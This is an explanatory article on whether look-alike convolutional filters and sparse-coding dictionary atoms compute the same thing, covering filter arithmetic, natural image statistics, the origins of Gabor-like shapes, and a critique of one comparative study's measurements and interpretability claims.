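# Do convolutional filters and dictionary atoms that look alike compute the same thing?

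## What are a convolutional filter and a dictionary atom?

A convolutional filter is a small array of numbers that a computer multiplies with each patch of an image to get one measurement per patch. A dictionary atom is a small piece of image that a computer scales and adds to other pieces to rebuild a patch. Filters are the working parts of convolutional neural networks, which brought the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, still describes these networks as a cornerstone of computer vision. Atoms come from sparse coding, a method with roots in neuroscience and signal processing that describes an image as the sum of a few parts. The numbers in both are learned from example images. Because each is a small grid of values, you can print it as a picture, with low values dark and high values bright. The two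 sets of pictures often look similar, with short bars, edges, and small patches of stripes that fade out at the border.

People naturally take such a picture to show what the unit detects. Whether they are right depends on what the computer does with the grid, so we explain the arithmetic first.

### Filters: from the image to the responses

To a computer, a greyscale image is a grid of brightness values. Read the grid row by row and it becomes a list. A 28 × 28 image, in the textbook's example, is a list of 784 numbers; a 16 × 16 patch is a list of 256. Call the patch x and the filter, a list of the same length, w. The dot product of the two multiplies the first number of one by the first of the other, the second by the second and so on, and adds up the results:

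w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

However large the patch, the outcome is a single number.

The Sobel filter, a hand-made edge detector in Georgia Tech lecture slides on image filtering, has the rows (−1, 0, 1), (−2, 0, 2) and (−1, 0, 1). On a patch of uniform brightness, the negative and positive weights cancel and the response is 0. If the right-hand column of the patch has brightness 50 and the rest has brightness 10, the patch contains a vertical edge. The left column then contributes −40 and the right column 200, so the response is 160. If the bright column is on the left instead, the response is −160. Doubling every brightness in the patch doubles the response.

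Convolution repeats this dot product across the image. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, describe the filter, or "kernel", sliding over the input and producing one sum of products at each location. Arranged by location, these sums form a grid called the activation map or feature map, which shows where in the image the filter responded and how strongly. In mathematics, convolution also flips the filter before sliding it. Deep learning practitioners omit the flip but still call the operation convolution. The omission does no harm when the weights are learned, because training can produce the filter in either orientation. For a colour image, the filter has three layers, for red, green and blue, and the products from all three are added into the same sum.

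A real layer has many filters. *The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (Kim, Onweller and colleagues, 2020) uses 128, each 16 × 16 pixels, and moves them 4 pixels at a time over colour images of 128 × 128 pixels. Each filter produces one 32 × 32 map, so the layer produces 128 maps.

All of this fits into one line of algebra. Let x now stand for the whole image as a list, and let W be a large table of numbers in which each row holds one filter at one position, with zeros everywhere else. Then the list of all responses is

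a = Wx

A network usually adds a constant, the bias, to each response and then replaces every negative number with zero. The second step is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit, and Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016) write it as ReLU(z) = max(z, 0) in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*. With a bias of −100, the Sobel response of 160 becomes 60, while the responses of 0 and −160 both become 0. This bias acts as a threshold that removes weak matches from the map. Filters in the same layer don't affect each other's responses, so removing 127 of the 128 filters would leave the remaining filter's map unchanged.

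### Atoms: from the coefficients to the image

A dictionary is also a table of numbers, usually written Φ or D, and its columns are the atoms. To rebuild a patch, one multiplies each atom φᵢ by a number aᵢ, its coefficient, and adds up the scaled atoms:

x ≈ Φa = a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + a₃φ₃ + …

Dictionaries can represent whole images as well as patches. In a dictionary for whole images, each atom appears at every position, and its coefficients form an activation map, as a filter's responses do.

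The equation a = Wx gives the filter responses a for an image x, while x ≈ Φa approximates an image from coefficients a. Someone who wants to describe a photograph already has the image, so they can compute the responses directly from the first equation but must solve the second for the coefficients. Kim and colleagues present W as the counterpart of an inverse of Φ. That is a fair intuition, though most dictionaries of interest are overcomplete and so have no inverse in the ordinary sense.

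A code is overcomplete when it has more coefficients than the input has numbers. In Kim and colleagues' set-up, an image has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 numbers and the code has 32 × 32 × 128 = 131,072 coefficients, more than two and a half times as many. Because the code is overcomplete, many different lists of coefficients rebuild the same image equally well, so coding an image requires a rule for choosing one.

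Sparse coding picks the description with few active atoms. Taken literally, the rule would be to find the list a with the fewest non-zero entries that still rebuilds x. That search is NP-hard, and Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2014), in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing*, note that beyond about thirty variables one has to approximate. The most common way round the difficulty charges for the size of the coefficients instead of their number. One looks for the a that makes this quantity as small as possible:

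½ ‖x − Φa‖² + λ (|a₁| + |a₂| + |a₃| + …)

x is the given image or patch, and Φ is the dictionary, which stays fixed during the search. Φa is the reconstruction, and x − Φa is its error at each pixel. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squares of these errors. The ½ is there only to simplify the derivative. The sum on the right adds the absolute values of all coefficients, and λ (lambda) is the penalty per unit of that sum. At λ = 0, the search minimizes only the reconstruction error. As λ rises, more coefficients become exactly zero and the reconstruction gets less accurate, until the best solution uses no atoms.

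For example, suppose a patch has two pixels, both with brightness 1, and there are three vectors of unit length, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). Used as filters, all three respond, with dot products of 1, 1 and 1.41. Used as atoms, the first two together can rebuild the patch with coefficients of 1 and 1, which total 2, while the third can rebuild it alone with a coefficient of 1.41. For any λ between 0 and 1.41, the formula is therefore minimized when the first two coefficients are exactly zero and the third is 1.41 − λ. If the third atom is removed from the dictionary, the other two get nonzero coefficients, provided λ is below 1. An atom's coefficient thus depends on which other atoms are in the dictionary, whereas a filter's response never depends on the other filters.

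One can see the answer in this example, but *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) notes that sparse recovery has no closed-form solution and typically takes repeated rounds, each working on what the previous ones left over. *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) lists this among the method's drawbacks, since every new input needs its own iterative optimisation, while a feedforward network needs one pass. In one family of algorithms for finding the coefficients, an active atom suppresses others that overlap with it. Learning the dictionary adds an outer loop, in which the computer finds coefficients for a batch of images with Φ fixed, adjusts Φ slightly to reduce the remaining error, and starts again.

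### Spatial frequency and the statistics of photographs

The pictures of filters and atoms differ mostly in how fine their stripes are and which way they run. Fineness is usually described by spatial frequency, which is how rapidly brightness changes from place to place. An evening sky that shades from pale to dark across a photograph has low spatial frequency. Print, grass and woven cloth contain much high frequency. UMass Boston's course page *Spatial vision* likens an image with only its low frequencies to what a short-sighted person sees without glasses. The Georgia Tech slides include a 1976 painting by Salvador Dalí in which Gala, seen from behind, looks out at the Mediterranean. From twenty metres away, it looks like a portrait of Abraham Lincoln, because distance removes the fine detail and leaves the coarse pattern that depicts him.

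A low-pass filter keeps slow changes and removes rapid ones, so it blurs. A high-pass filter does the reverse, so the sky turns an even grey while outlines, texture and lettering remain. A band-pass filter keeps a middle range. One tuned to the width of the slats in a garden fence would respond to the slats but hardly to the shading of the sky behind them or the grain of the wood. Every convolutional filter can be described in these terms, because sliding a filter over an image has the same effect as multiplying each spatial frequency in the image by a fixed factor. The filter blocks frequencies whose factor is near zero. The Sobel weights add up to zero, so the Sobel filter blocks uniform brightness.

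A filter's response also depends on which frequencies its images contain, and photographs are far from random in this respect. If one pixel is bright, its neighbour is probably bright as well. The covariance of two pixels measures this relationship. It is the product of the two pixels' deviations from their average values, averaged over many images. It is large and positive when the pixels brighten and darken together, and zero when they have no linear relation, as in television static. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) reports that neighbouring pixels in natural images are strongly correlated and that the correlation weakens with distance. It also describes an experiment by Kersten in which people guessed missing pixels in an image with four bits per pixel. From the share of correct guesses, Kersten estimated that a pixel carried only about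 1.4 bits of information beyond what its surroundings supplied.

When pixels resemble their neighbours, brightness changes slowly across the image, and slow changes correspond to low spatial frequencies. The power spectrum of a set of images gives the strength of the fluctuations at each spatial frequency. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) explains that this spectrum is the Fourier transform of the correlation between pixels as a function of their separation. The covariance and the spectrum therefore contain the same information.

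Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured the spectrum of six photographs from England and Greece that contained no buildings or roads. Amplitude fell off roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency, and power, the square of amplitude, roughly as 1/f². Many later measurements agree. This pattern is an average, and Field names exceptions such as a field of grass or the night sky. Simoncelli and Olshausen say the cause is debated. Candidates include the sharp edges of objects, which have a 1/f² power spectrum themselves, and the wide range of sizes and distances at which objects appear.

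Natural images hold most of their energy at low frequencies, but Field also found roughly equal energy in every octave, or doubling of frequency. Both are true because a higher octave contains many more frequencies, each weaker. Under an exact 1/f² law, an image with frequencies from 1 to 128 cycles per picture spans seven octaves. The lowest four, up to 16 cycles, hold four sevenths of the energy in about one sixty-fourth of the components. JPEG compression relies on this imbalance when it coarsely rounds the high-frequency components of each 8 × 8 block. Many of them become zero, and few viewers notice.

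### The dictionary of 1996

Early sparse methods in signal processing used hand-designed dictionaries, such as wavelets. Olshausen and Field, two psychologists at Cornell University, introduced learned dictionaries while trying to explain cells in the brain. Hubel and Wiesel had found that neurons in the early visual cortex of cats and monkeys respond to oriented edges and bars within a small region of the visual field, called the neuron's receptive field. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether a preference for sparse descriptions would be enough to produce these edge and bar shapes.

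They took ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest and whitened them, removing the correlations between pixels. To do this, they multiplied the amplitude at each frequency f by f, which cancels the 1/f fall-off, and cut off the very highest frequencies. Without whitening, the squared error would have given more weight to low frequencies. They then drew 16 × 16 patches from the images and trained 192 atoms from random starting values, using an objective of the kind given above: squared error plus a penalty on activity. After some 400,000 presentations, nearly all the atoms had become localised (confined to part of the patch), oriented and band-pass. On average, their bandwidth was 1.1 octaves and their length was 1.3 times their width, compared with about 1.5 octaves and 2 times for the "simple cells" of the visual cortex. The match is rough, but nobody had built edges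 or stripes into the model. Principal component analysis, which uses only the covariance of the pixels, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch.

The paper started a line of research that includes *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which traces its method back to the paper and learns a dictionary from the internal activity of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The paper also made the picture of the dictionary famous, but the printed atoms are not strictly the receptive fields of the units, as Olshausen and Field point out in a companion paper, *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (1996). Each unit receives the dot product of its atom with the image, but its final value also depends on the other active units and the penalty for activity. When Olshausen and Field mapped each unit's response with small spots of light, the receptive fields resembled the atoms but were confined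 to a smaller area, as one would expect because sparseness makes the units more selective.

So even within one model, a unit's picture differed slightly from what the unit responded to. A convolutional filter's response depends on the dot product and a threshold, but not on a sparsity penalty or the other units. Do a filter and an atom with the same picture do the same job?

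## Why do filters and atoms so often look alike?

Procedures with quite different aims produce the same "Gabor-like" shapes, so a striped filter in a convolutional network is not good evidence of sparse coding. A Gabor function is a wave of dark and bright stripes multiplied by a bell-shaped bump, so the stripes are strongest in the middle and fade towards the border. If the bump is narrow, only one or two stripes remain, and the picture looks like an edge or a bar.

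### Different aims, similar pictures

Sparse coding, as in Olshausen and Field's dictionary, produces these shapes because it has to rebuild each patch from few atoms. Photographs contain many contours, and one edge-shaped atom can account for much of a patch that contains a contour. The form of the decoder seems to matter little. In *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, Evtimova and LeCun (2021) trained systems in which an encoder network learns to predict the sparse coefficients, and in some of them they replaced the dictionary with a two-layer network. Training on photographs produced gratings and Gabor-like shapes with either decoder.

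Independent component analysis (ICA) instead looks for filters whose responses depart as far as possible from a bell curve. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) describe it as a search for the filter w of length 1 that maximises the average of G(w · x) over whitened patches x, where G measures the departure from a bell curve. One choice of G is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the response minus 3. It is zero for a bell curve and large when most responses are close to zero and a few are very strong. An edge filter has such responses because it barely responds to sky or a bare wall, but responds strongly when a contour falls in the right place at the right angle. A filter with random weights adds up many pixels with random signs, so its responses are close to a bell curve.

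AlexNet, the network behind the 2012 breakthrough, was trained to name the object in a photograph, with no requirement to reconstruct the image or keep its responses sparse. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues note in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* that its first layer, like those of many later networks, still contains filters that resemble Gabor functions or blobs of colour.

Ricci and colleagues found that AlexNet's filters resemble ICA filters learned from 100,000 patches of ImageNet, the photo collection used to train AlexNet. The principal components of the same patches again spread over the whole patch. They also followed three convolutional networks through training. The excess kurtosis of the first-layer responses started near zero and rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, when Gabor shapes appeared in AlexNet. This timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that learning to name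 objects pushes the first layer towards the long-tailed responses that ICA directly optimizes for.

The shape also doesn't depend on one training method. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) compares backpropagation, the standard method, with two methods that rely on random perturbations. All three produced broadly Gabor-like first-layer filters on ImageNet, though one of the perturbation methods added a fine salt-and-pepper pattern.

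Some networks, however, learn colour filters instead of stripes. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour pictures, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports filters with patches of opposed colours. The study scored how strongly each filter concentrates on particular spatial frequencies. Filters trained by backpropagation averaged 1.99 and untrained filters 1.73, with standard deviations of about 0.5, so training made little difference. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained an AlexNet on groupings of images made by the computer, and most of its first-layer filters captured only colour. When the researchers passed the images through Sobel filters first, the network learned edge detectors.

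### One learning rule behind several methods

Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, explain why sparse coding and ICA agree. They start from Hebbian learning, a model of the brain in which a connection changes according to the activity at both of its ends. For a unit with filter w and input patch x, their general rule is

Δw ∝ x f(w · x)

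Here Δw is the change in the filter, and ∝ means "proportional to". The rule multiplies each patch by a number that depends on the filter's response, given by the curve f, and adds the result to the filter. The rule is nonlinear when f isn't a straight line.

Sparse coding with a single atom φ of length 1 reduces to this rule in two steps. First, the computer finds the coefficient. If coefficients can't be negative, the best one is a = φ · x − λ, or zero when that difference is negative. Write this as a = g(φ · x). Second, it adjusts the atom to reduce the reconstruction error:

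Δφ ∝ (x − aφ) a = x a − a²φ

The last term is a multiple of φ, so it changes the atom's length but not its shape. The remaining term, x g(φ · x), is the general rule with f = g. ICA also follows the general rule, but its response is linear and its learning step is nonlinear. When there are several atoms, each atom's update uses the part of the patch that the others do not reconstruct. This spreads the atoms over different positions and orientations.

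On average, the rule increases the mean of F(w · x), where F is the integral of f. To predict which shape a method will learn, one can therefore look for the filter with the highest mean F on the training images. Brito and Gerstner compared a random pattern, an edge running across the whole patch and a small localised edge on whitened patches of natural images, using five curves from existing models. The localised edge had the highest mean F for all five curves.

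They also ran the learning itself with ten curves. Seven gave localised, oriented filters, and the same seven with their signs reversed gave random patterns. The straight line failed because all directions in whitened data have equal variance, so variance alone cannot distinguish one direction from another. The other two curves were symmetric around zero and gave localised filters without an orientation.

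A single unit is enough for all this, so the basic shape requires neither an overcomplete dictionary nor competition between atoms. Brito and Gerstner conclude that researchers can't tell one model from another by observing "oriented filters".

Their derivation doesn't extend to AlexNet. Backpropagation also changes a first-layer filter by adding multiples of patches, but the multiplier depends on the correct label, all the later layers, and the filter's own response. For supervised networks, the evidence for the link to ICA comes from measurements such as those of Ricci and colleagues.

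### Could convolution itself be the cause?

The explanations so far rely on the content of photographs. Hadji and Wildes (2020), in *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, argue that the architecture is responsible. Take any filter h and apply it to a wave of frequency u, written as the complex exponential e^(iux), which is shorthand for cos(ux) + i sin(ux). Convolution gives

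∫ e^(iu(x−s)) h(s) ds = e^(iux) ∫ e^(−ius) h(s) ds

The integral on the right doesn't depend on the position x, so it is a constant. The output is the same wave multiplied by that constant, which makes the wave an eigenfunction of convolution. This is why filtering multiplies each spatial frequency by a fixed factor.

These waves extend forever, whereas a network's filters are small. Hadji and Wildes therefore multiply the wave by a window that falls off from its centre. With a bell-shaped window, the result is a Gabor function, a band-pass filter centred on u. They conclude that convolutional layers should learn such filters at every depth, whatever the images contain. As support, they cite 1986 experiments in which Ralph Linsker trained a network on random noise with a Hebbian rule and still obtained oriented filters.

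They also fitted Gabor functions to every convolutional filter in AlexNet and two later networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. In AlexNet, the median error was below 0.04 in the first layer and below 0.02 in the others. For comparison, adding about 6% random noise to a perfect Gabor function gives an error of 0.04. Gabor functions fitted the first layers of ResNet50 and VGG16 less well, but they fitted the later layers about as well as AlexNet's.

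The mathematics is correct, but it holds for every filter h, including a blur or a grid of random numbers. It identifies the inputs that convolution leaves intact. To predict which filters training will produce, one also has to assume that a layer does best by dividing its input into local frequency bands. The good fits in deep layers are also less impressive than they seem, because many of those filters have only 3 × 3 weights, and a flexible smooth function can come close to many sets of nine numbers.

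The exceptions above also count against the strong version of the claim. The networks with colour patches were convolutional and had small filters, but stripes did not appear. Conversely, ICA and the single Hebbian unit learn Gabor-like shapes from separate patches without convolution.

Part of the argument still holds, because photographs have roughly the same statistics in every part of the frame, and this symmetry makes waves special for images as well as for convolution. Ricci and colleagues use it to explain why principal components are stripes across the whole patch. It doesn't explain why the stripes in filters and atoms are confined to a small area. In ICA and sparse coding, they are confined because responses to contours are long-tailed.

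### Blobs from noise

In *A Single Model Explains both Visual and Auditory Precortical Coding*, Shan, Tong and Cottrell (2016) describe an experiment that separates the spectrum of photographs from their contours. They modelled the retina, which processes images before the signals reach the cortex. Their model rebuilds a patch from a limited number of units, as principal component analysis does, but it also penalises connections between pixels and units. With 100 units on 20 × 20 patches, about 96% of the possible connections were exactly zero.

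They then trained the model on pink noise, random images with the same 1/f fall-off in amplitude as photographs but no objects or contours. It learned essentially the same shapes it had learned from natural scenes. On white noise, which has no correlations between pixels, it learned single-pixel features.

The atoms from pink noise, however, were round blobs rather than Gabor-like shapes, and the matching filters had a centre of one sign and a surround of the other, like the receptive fields of cells in the retina. So the spectrum alone can produce centre-surround filters, but it can't produce edge filters through ICA. If the noise is Gaussian, whitening leaves data that are alike in all directions, so every filter of length 1 has the same bell-shaped distribution of responses and gets the same ICA score.

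### What careful measurement can reveal

An atom's general look is weak evidence of its origin, but the exact width and spacing of its stripes are better evidence. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Sparseness-Enforcing Projections*, Thom, Rapp and Palm (2016) trained dictionaries of 256 atoms on 3.1 million patches from photographs of foliage. They fixed the sparseness of the coefficients on a scale from 0 (all equal) to 1 (only one non-zero), then fitted a Gabor function to each atom. As sparseness rose from 0.7 to 0.999, the stripes became coarser and the bump wider. At 0.75, most atoms were dark on one side and bright on the other, like an edge. At 0.99, many were symmetrical, like a bar.

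Thom and colleagues reason that when a patch is limited to very few atoms, coarse patterns reduce the error most. Evtimova and LeCun saw the same trend on ImageNet patches, where a weaker sparsity penalty produced more atoms with high spatial frequencies.

Someone who knew every other training setting could therefore estimate the sparsity level from the atoms. In practice, those other settings also affect the atoms' shapes. Brito and Gerstner found that penalising the number of active units, instead of the size of their activity, gave shorter shapes. But the shapes also differed substantially between networks of 50 and 1,000 units, and incomplete whitening changed them even more. With four units and incompletely whitened images, the filters spread over most of the patch, much like principal components.

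Dictionaries trained with the same objective on the same images can still learn atoms with different shapes. In *Kernel Heterogeneity Improves Sparseness of Natural Images Representations*, Ladret, Casanova and Perrinet (2023) trained three convolutional dictionaries of 144 atoms on more than a thousand photographs. One started from random values and two from different sets of ready-made oriented filters. After training, the atoms still looked quite different across the dictionaries, but all three dictionaries were about equally sparse and rebuilt the images about equally well.

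### Eight shapes in recent networks

Work since 2025 has found recurring filter shapes far beyond the first layer in networks with depthwise convolutions. These networks apply a separate small filter to each incoming map and mix the maps afterwards, which makes the spatial filters easy to inspect at any depth. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced the filters of such networks to eight patterns. They replaced each of the 49,632 filters in the largest version of ConvNeXt V2 with a copy of one of the eight, adjusted only in contrast and base level. Without retraining, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. In the much smaller Tiny version, it fell from 83.0% to 76.7%. Eight random patterns reduced accuracy in both networks to about 0.1%, the level of guessing among a thousand classes, so the shapes matter to the computation.

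*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) describes eight filters. One is a blob, one sharpens the image, two are centred edge shapes, and four are very fine, off-centre edge shapes. Filters built from simple formulas for these shapes worked almost as well in a ConvNeXt network as the learned ones.

Because these networks use so few patterns, almost any filter in one will closely resemble a filter in another, and the resemblance is little evidence of what either detects. The same patterns also recur at all depths. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee and colleagues took filters from a network trained on man-made objects, shuffled them across layers and froze them in a new network, which then learned to recognise natural objects. It reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for a network with its own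 filters. An edge-shaped filter near the input responds to changes in something close to image brightness, while the same filter in a late layer responds to changes in whatever is represented by the map it receives from earlier layers.

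## What did the direct comparison of look-alike filters and atoms find?

Kim and colleagues trained a set of atoms and a set of filters on the same images, picked a few that look alike, and compared where they respond. The filters responded to most of the fine detail in an image, while the matching atoms had a coefficient of zero almost everywhere. From this and some related measurements, they conclude that sparse coding gives a more interpretable model than a standard deep network. The difference in responses is large, but its cause is much less clear, and it is weak evidence for the conclusion about interpretability.

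### Two models of the same size

The images were 1,000 colour charts and graphs, each 128 × 128 pixels. Charts are mostly thin lines, lettering, flat patches of colour and blank background. A unit that looks like a line therefore has many places to respond, and a reader can easily check whether there was a line where it responded.

Both models have 128 elements of 16 × 16 pixels, which repeat every 4 pixels across the image. In one model, the elements are atoms whose coefficients are computed by the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a recurrent network in which each active atom suppresses overlapping atoms until the coefficients settle. The other model is a convolutional autoencoder, in which one layer of filters turns the image into activation maps and the network rebuilds the image from them.

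Both codes are overcomplete by a factor of 2.67. The stride, the distance between neighbouring positions, is 4 pixels, so there is one position for every 4 × 4 block of pixels. Each position has 128 coefficients, one for each element, and each block has 16 pixels with three colour values, which gives 128 / (16 × 3) = 2.67.

The size of the atoms doesn't affect this. Schultz, Paiton and colleagues (2014), in *Replicating Kernels with a Short Stride Allows Sparse Reconstructions*, found that it makes little difference in practice either. They trained convolutional dictionaries with LCA on video frames and enlarged the patches from 8 × 8 to 64 × 64 pixels. The learned shapes stayed about the same size, leaving most of a large patch blank, and the reconstructions were about equally good. The stride mattered a great deal. With 32 atoms and a stride of 4, the code was twice overcomplete, most atoms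 were Gabor-like, and the reconstructions were good. With the same number of atoms and a stride of 16, the code had only an eighth as many coefficients as the image had pixels, and the reconstruction was extremely poor.

Size does determine how much the atoms overlap. With 16 × 16 elements at a stride of 4, sixteen positions cover each pixel away from the border, so 16 × 128 = 2,048 coefficients can contribute to its brightness. Sparse coding must use only a handful of them, while nothing limits how many the autoencoder uses.

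### Why the autoencoder needed noise

Kim and colleagues first trained a plain autoencoder, but it learned no recognisable filters, so there was nothing to pair with the atoms. This is a known problem with overcomplete autoencoders. Each 4 × 4 block contains 48 numbers and the model has 128 filters per block, so 48 filters with a single non-zero weight each could pass the block on unchanged and allow a perfect reconstruction. Many scrambled mixtures of those 48 filters would work equally well because the decoder can unscramble them, so filters that look like lines needn't give a lower training error than random patterns.

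The usual remedy is to corrupt the input and ask for the clean image back. Such a denoising autoencoder minimises the average of

‖x − Φ s(Wx̃ + b)‖²

where x is the clean image, x̃ the same image with noise, W the filters, b the biases, s the activation function (ReLU, for instance) and Φ the decoder. A network that copies x̃ also copies the noise. It does better with filters that combine evidence from many pixels that vary together in real images.

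Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2010), in *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders*, found that adding noise to the inputs during training greatly changed how the filters looked. They used 12 × 12 patches of whitened nature photographs and 200 hidden units, more than the 144 pixels in a patch. Without noise, the filters looked entirely random. A penalty on large weights, tried at ten strengths, produced a few blobs but never a Gabor-like filter. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 produced Gabor-like edge detectors. Setting random pixels to black or white also produced Gabor-like filters, and setting 55% of the pixels to zero produced gratings. On handwritten digits, more noise produced larger shapes, from small blobs to whole pen strokes.

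Adding noise produces recognisable filters less reliably in convolutional models. In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) trained a convolutional autoencoder with 16 maps on photographs of house numbers, randomly deleting 20% of the input and half of the hidden units. It still learned 16 single-pixel filters, each of which copied the image. Kim and colleagues got recognisable filters by adding noise, but they could not raise the noise much because training became unstable at a level of 1.0.

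The filters' appearance depends on the amount of noise, which has no counterpart in the sparse coding model. A different amount could have given different filters, and so different pairs to compare.

### Red lines, blue lines and everything else

Kim and colleagues picked by eye two trained filters, one that looks like a red line and one that looks like a blue line, and picked a matching pair of atoms the same way. Both filters responded to most of the fine detail in the image, and their activation maps were almost identical, though their appearance would suggest that one responds to red lines and the other to blue ones. The matching atoms were active at only a few places.

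The choice of images may account for part of the agreement between the two filters, because charts often have black text and axes on white paper. A red line on white lowers only the green and blue values, a blue line lowers only red and green, and a black line lowers all three. Suppose the red-line filter has a weight of −1 for green and blue along the line and 0 for red, and the blue-line filter has −1 for red and green and 0 for blue. If brightness is measured as the departure from white, each filter gives a response of 2 per pixel to a line in its own colour and 1 to a line in the other's colour. Both give 2 to a black line, so they would agree perfectly on a chart drawn in black.

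That doesn't explain why a line filter would respond to detail that isn't a line. A plausible explanation is that the filters pass high spatial frequencies in general, so anything small and sharp produces a response. But Kim and colleagues never measured the filters' frequency response, which would have taken only a Fourier transform of each set of weights.

In a single 16 × 16 patch, five of the 128 atoms (3.9%) were active, compared with all 128 filters. This was fairly typical for the atoms, since activity across the dictionary was generally below 4%. Some atoms also seemed to have a recognisable subject. One was active on large lettering and multi-line text, and another on empty space.

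Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to competition between atoms. They compare it to explaining a broken window, where finding one cause leaves less reason to suspect the others. In sparse coding, when one atom accounts for a line, its neighbours have less left to account for, so an active atom is informative about that part of the image. In the autoencoder, many units represent the same part at once, which Kim and colleagues say makes the explanation for any one unit's activity "highly confounded".

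### A correlation of 420.80

They measured the overlap between units by computing a cross-correlation. Its mean was 29.54 for the atoms and 420.80 for the filters, about fourteen times as high. They also list two standard deviations for each model, one of which is larger for the atoms than for the filters.

A correlation usually lies between −1 and 1, but these scores don't. The simplest cross-correlation of two activation maps multiplies their values at each position and adds up the products. Keeping the score between −1 and 1 also requires subtracting each map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without that step, the score depends on how strong and frequent the responses are, as well as on whether they rise and fall together.

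An invented example using maps with 1,024 positions, as in this experiment, shows how badly this can mislead. Suppose two atoms both have a coefficient of 0.85 at the same 41 positions (4% of the map) and zero elsewhere. Their maps are identical, so their normalised correlation is 1, but the sum of products is only 41 × 0.85² ≈ 30. Now suppose the responses of two filters vary slightly and independently around 0.64. Their normalised correlation is close to 0, but the sum of products is about 1,024 × 0.64² ≈ 419. These sums roughly match the experiment's scores for atoms and filters, even though the invented atoms are perfect duplicates and the invented filters are unrelated.

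The real filters were probably related, because the red and blue maps looked so similar. But the averages add little to that observation. Sparse maps score low almost automatically. For example, two atoms that are each active at 4% of positions, independently of each other, are both active at only 0.16% of them. The atoms' low score may therefore mostly reflect how few of them are active.

### Dense responses were to be expected

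The count of 5 against 128 has a similar weakness. The 128 responses come from convolving the filters with the patch, and a dot product of real numbers is almost never exactly zero. LCA sets a coefficient to exactly zero whenever the atom's internal value falls below a threshold. So the difference in counts is partly due to LCA's threshold, since the raw filter responses have not gone through one. The number of large responses among the 128 would be more informative.

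More importantly, only the sparse coding model was explicitly pushed to be sparse. The autoencoder's objective contains only the reconstruction error, so it can use all its filters without penalty.

However, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2015) showed in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* that denoising can itself encourage sparsity. For small Gaussian noise, the denoising objective is roughly the plain objective plus a penalty proportional to the noise variance. With suitable activation functions, that penalty can lower the average input to each hidden unit until the unit is off for most images. Their conditions favour ReLU and, less securely, the S-shaped sigmoid function. They don't guarantee this effect for tanh, another S-shaped function, because its output approaches −1 instead of 0 for strongly negative inputs. Only ReLU gives exact zeros. Their derivation also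 assumes whitened data and a trainable bias. So a denoising autoencoder can become fairly sparse without an explicit penalty, but it may not.

A better comparison for LCA would have been a feedforward network whose training enforces sparsity, and one already existed. Makhzani and Frey replaced the noise with a rule that keeps only the largest response in each activation map during training and sets the others to zero. They could make the responses sparser still by keeping only the strongest few percent of each filter's winners across a batch of images. This stopped the copying. Trained on whitened patches from ImageNet, the model learned a varied dictionary that included detectors for corners, circles and blobs. After training they turned the rule off, which left an ordinary feedforward encoder.

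Their encoder had several layers, so it would need some adaptation before its filters could be compared with those of Kim and colleagues. If filters from sparse training still responded to all fine detail in this control, the missing penalty could not explain the contrast, and the case for competition would be stronger. If they became selective, much of the contrast would have come from the training objective.

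### Too many differences at once

The two models differ in more than the penalty. Each learned its own weights, so an atom and a filter matched by eye look similar but still have different weights. The models also compute their responses differently, one through repeated rounds of competition and the other in a single pass. Any of these differences could have made the filters respond more broadly. Isolating the effect of competition requires keeping the weights the same and changing only how the responses are computed, as Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020) did with photographs of natural scenes in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*.

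Another problem is that Kim and colleagues discuss only a few of the 16,384 possible pairs of 128 atoms and 128 filters. Those few may well be typical, but there is no way to tell. A computer could have matched every filter with its most similar atom, allowing for small shifts in position, and then compared the responses of all the pairs. That would also have shown whether pairs that look more alike respond more alike.

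They call the autoencoder a "CNN", which could also mislead readers, because most people know convolutional networks as many-layered classifiers such as AlexNet. This one has a single layer of filters, and its only task is to remove noise from charts. A classifier's first layer has to supply whatever helps the later layers identify the object. That may favour broader or narrower responses, but the experiment doesn't show which.

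The conclusion goes furthest beyond the evidence on interpretability. The argument is that a person can keep five active atoms in mind but not 128 active filters. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which Kim and colleagues cite, similarly values sparsity because people can handle at most about seven items at once, give or take two. But it makes the point for structured data, and adds that sparsity isn't useful in some domains. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) likewise recommends sparsity for tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or income, and warns that more sparsity does not always make a model easier to interpret. Atoms don't come with such meanings. Five is also the count for only one patch. If 4% of the coefficients for a whole chart are active, that is more than 5,000 coefficients, too many for anyone to take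 in at a glance.

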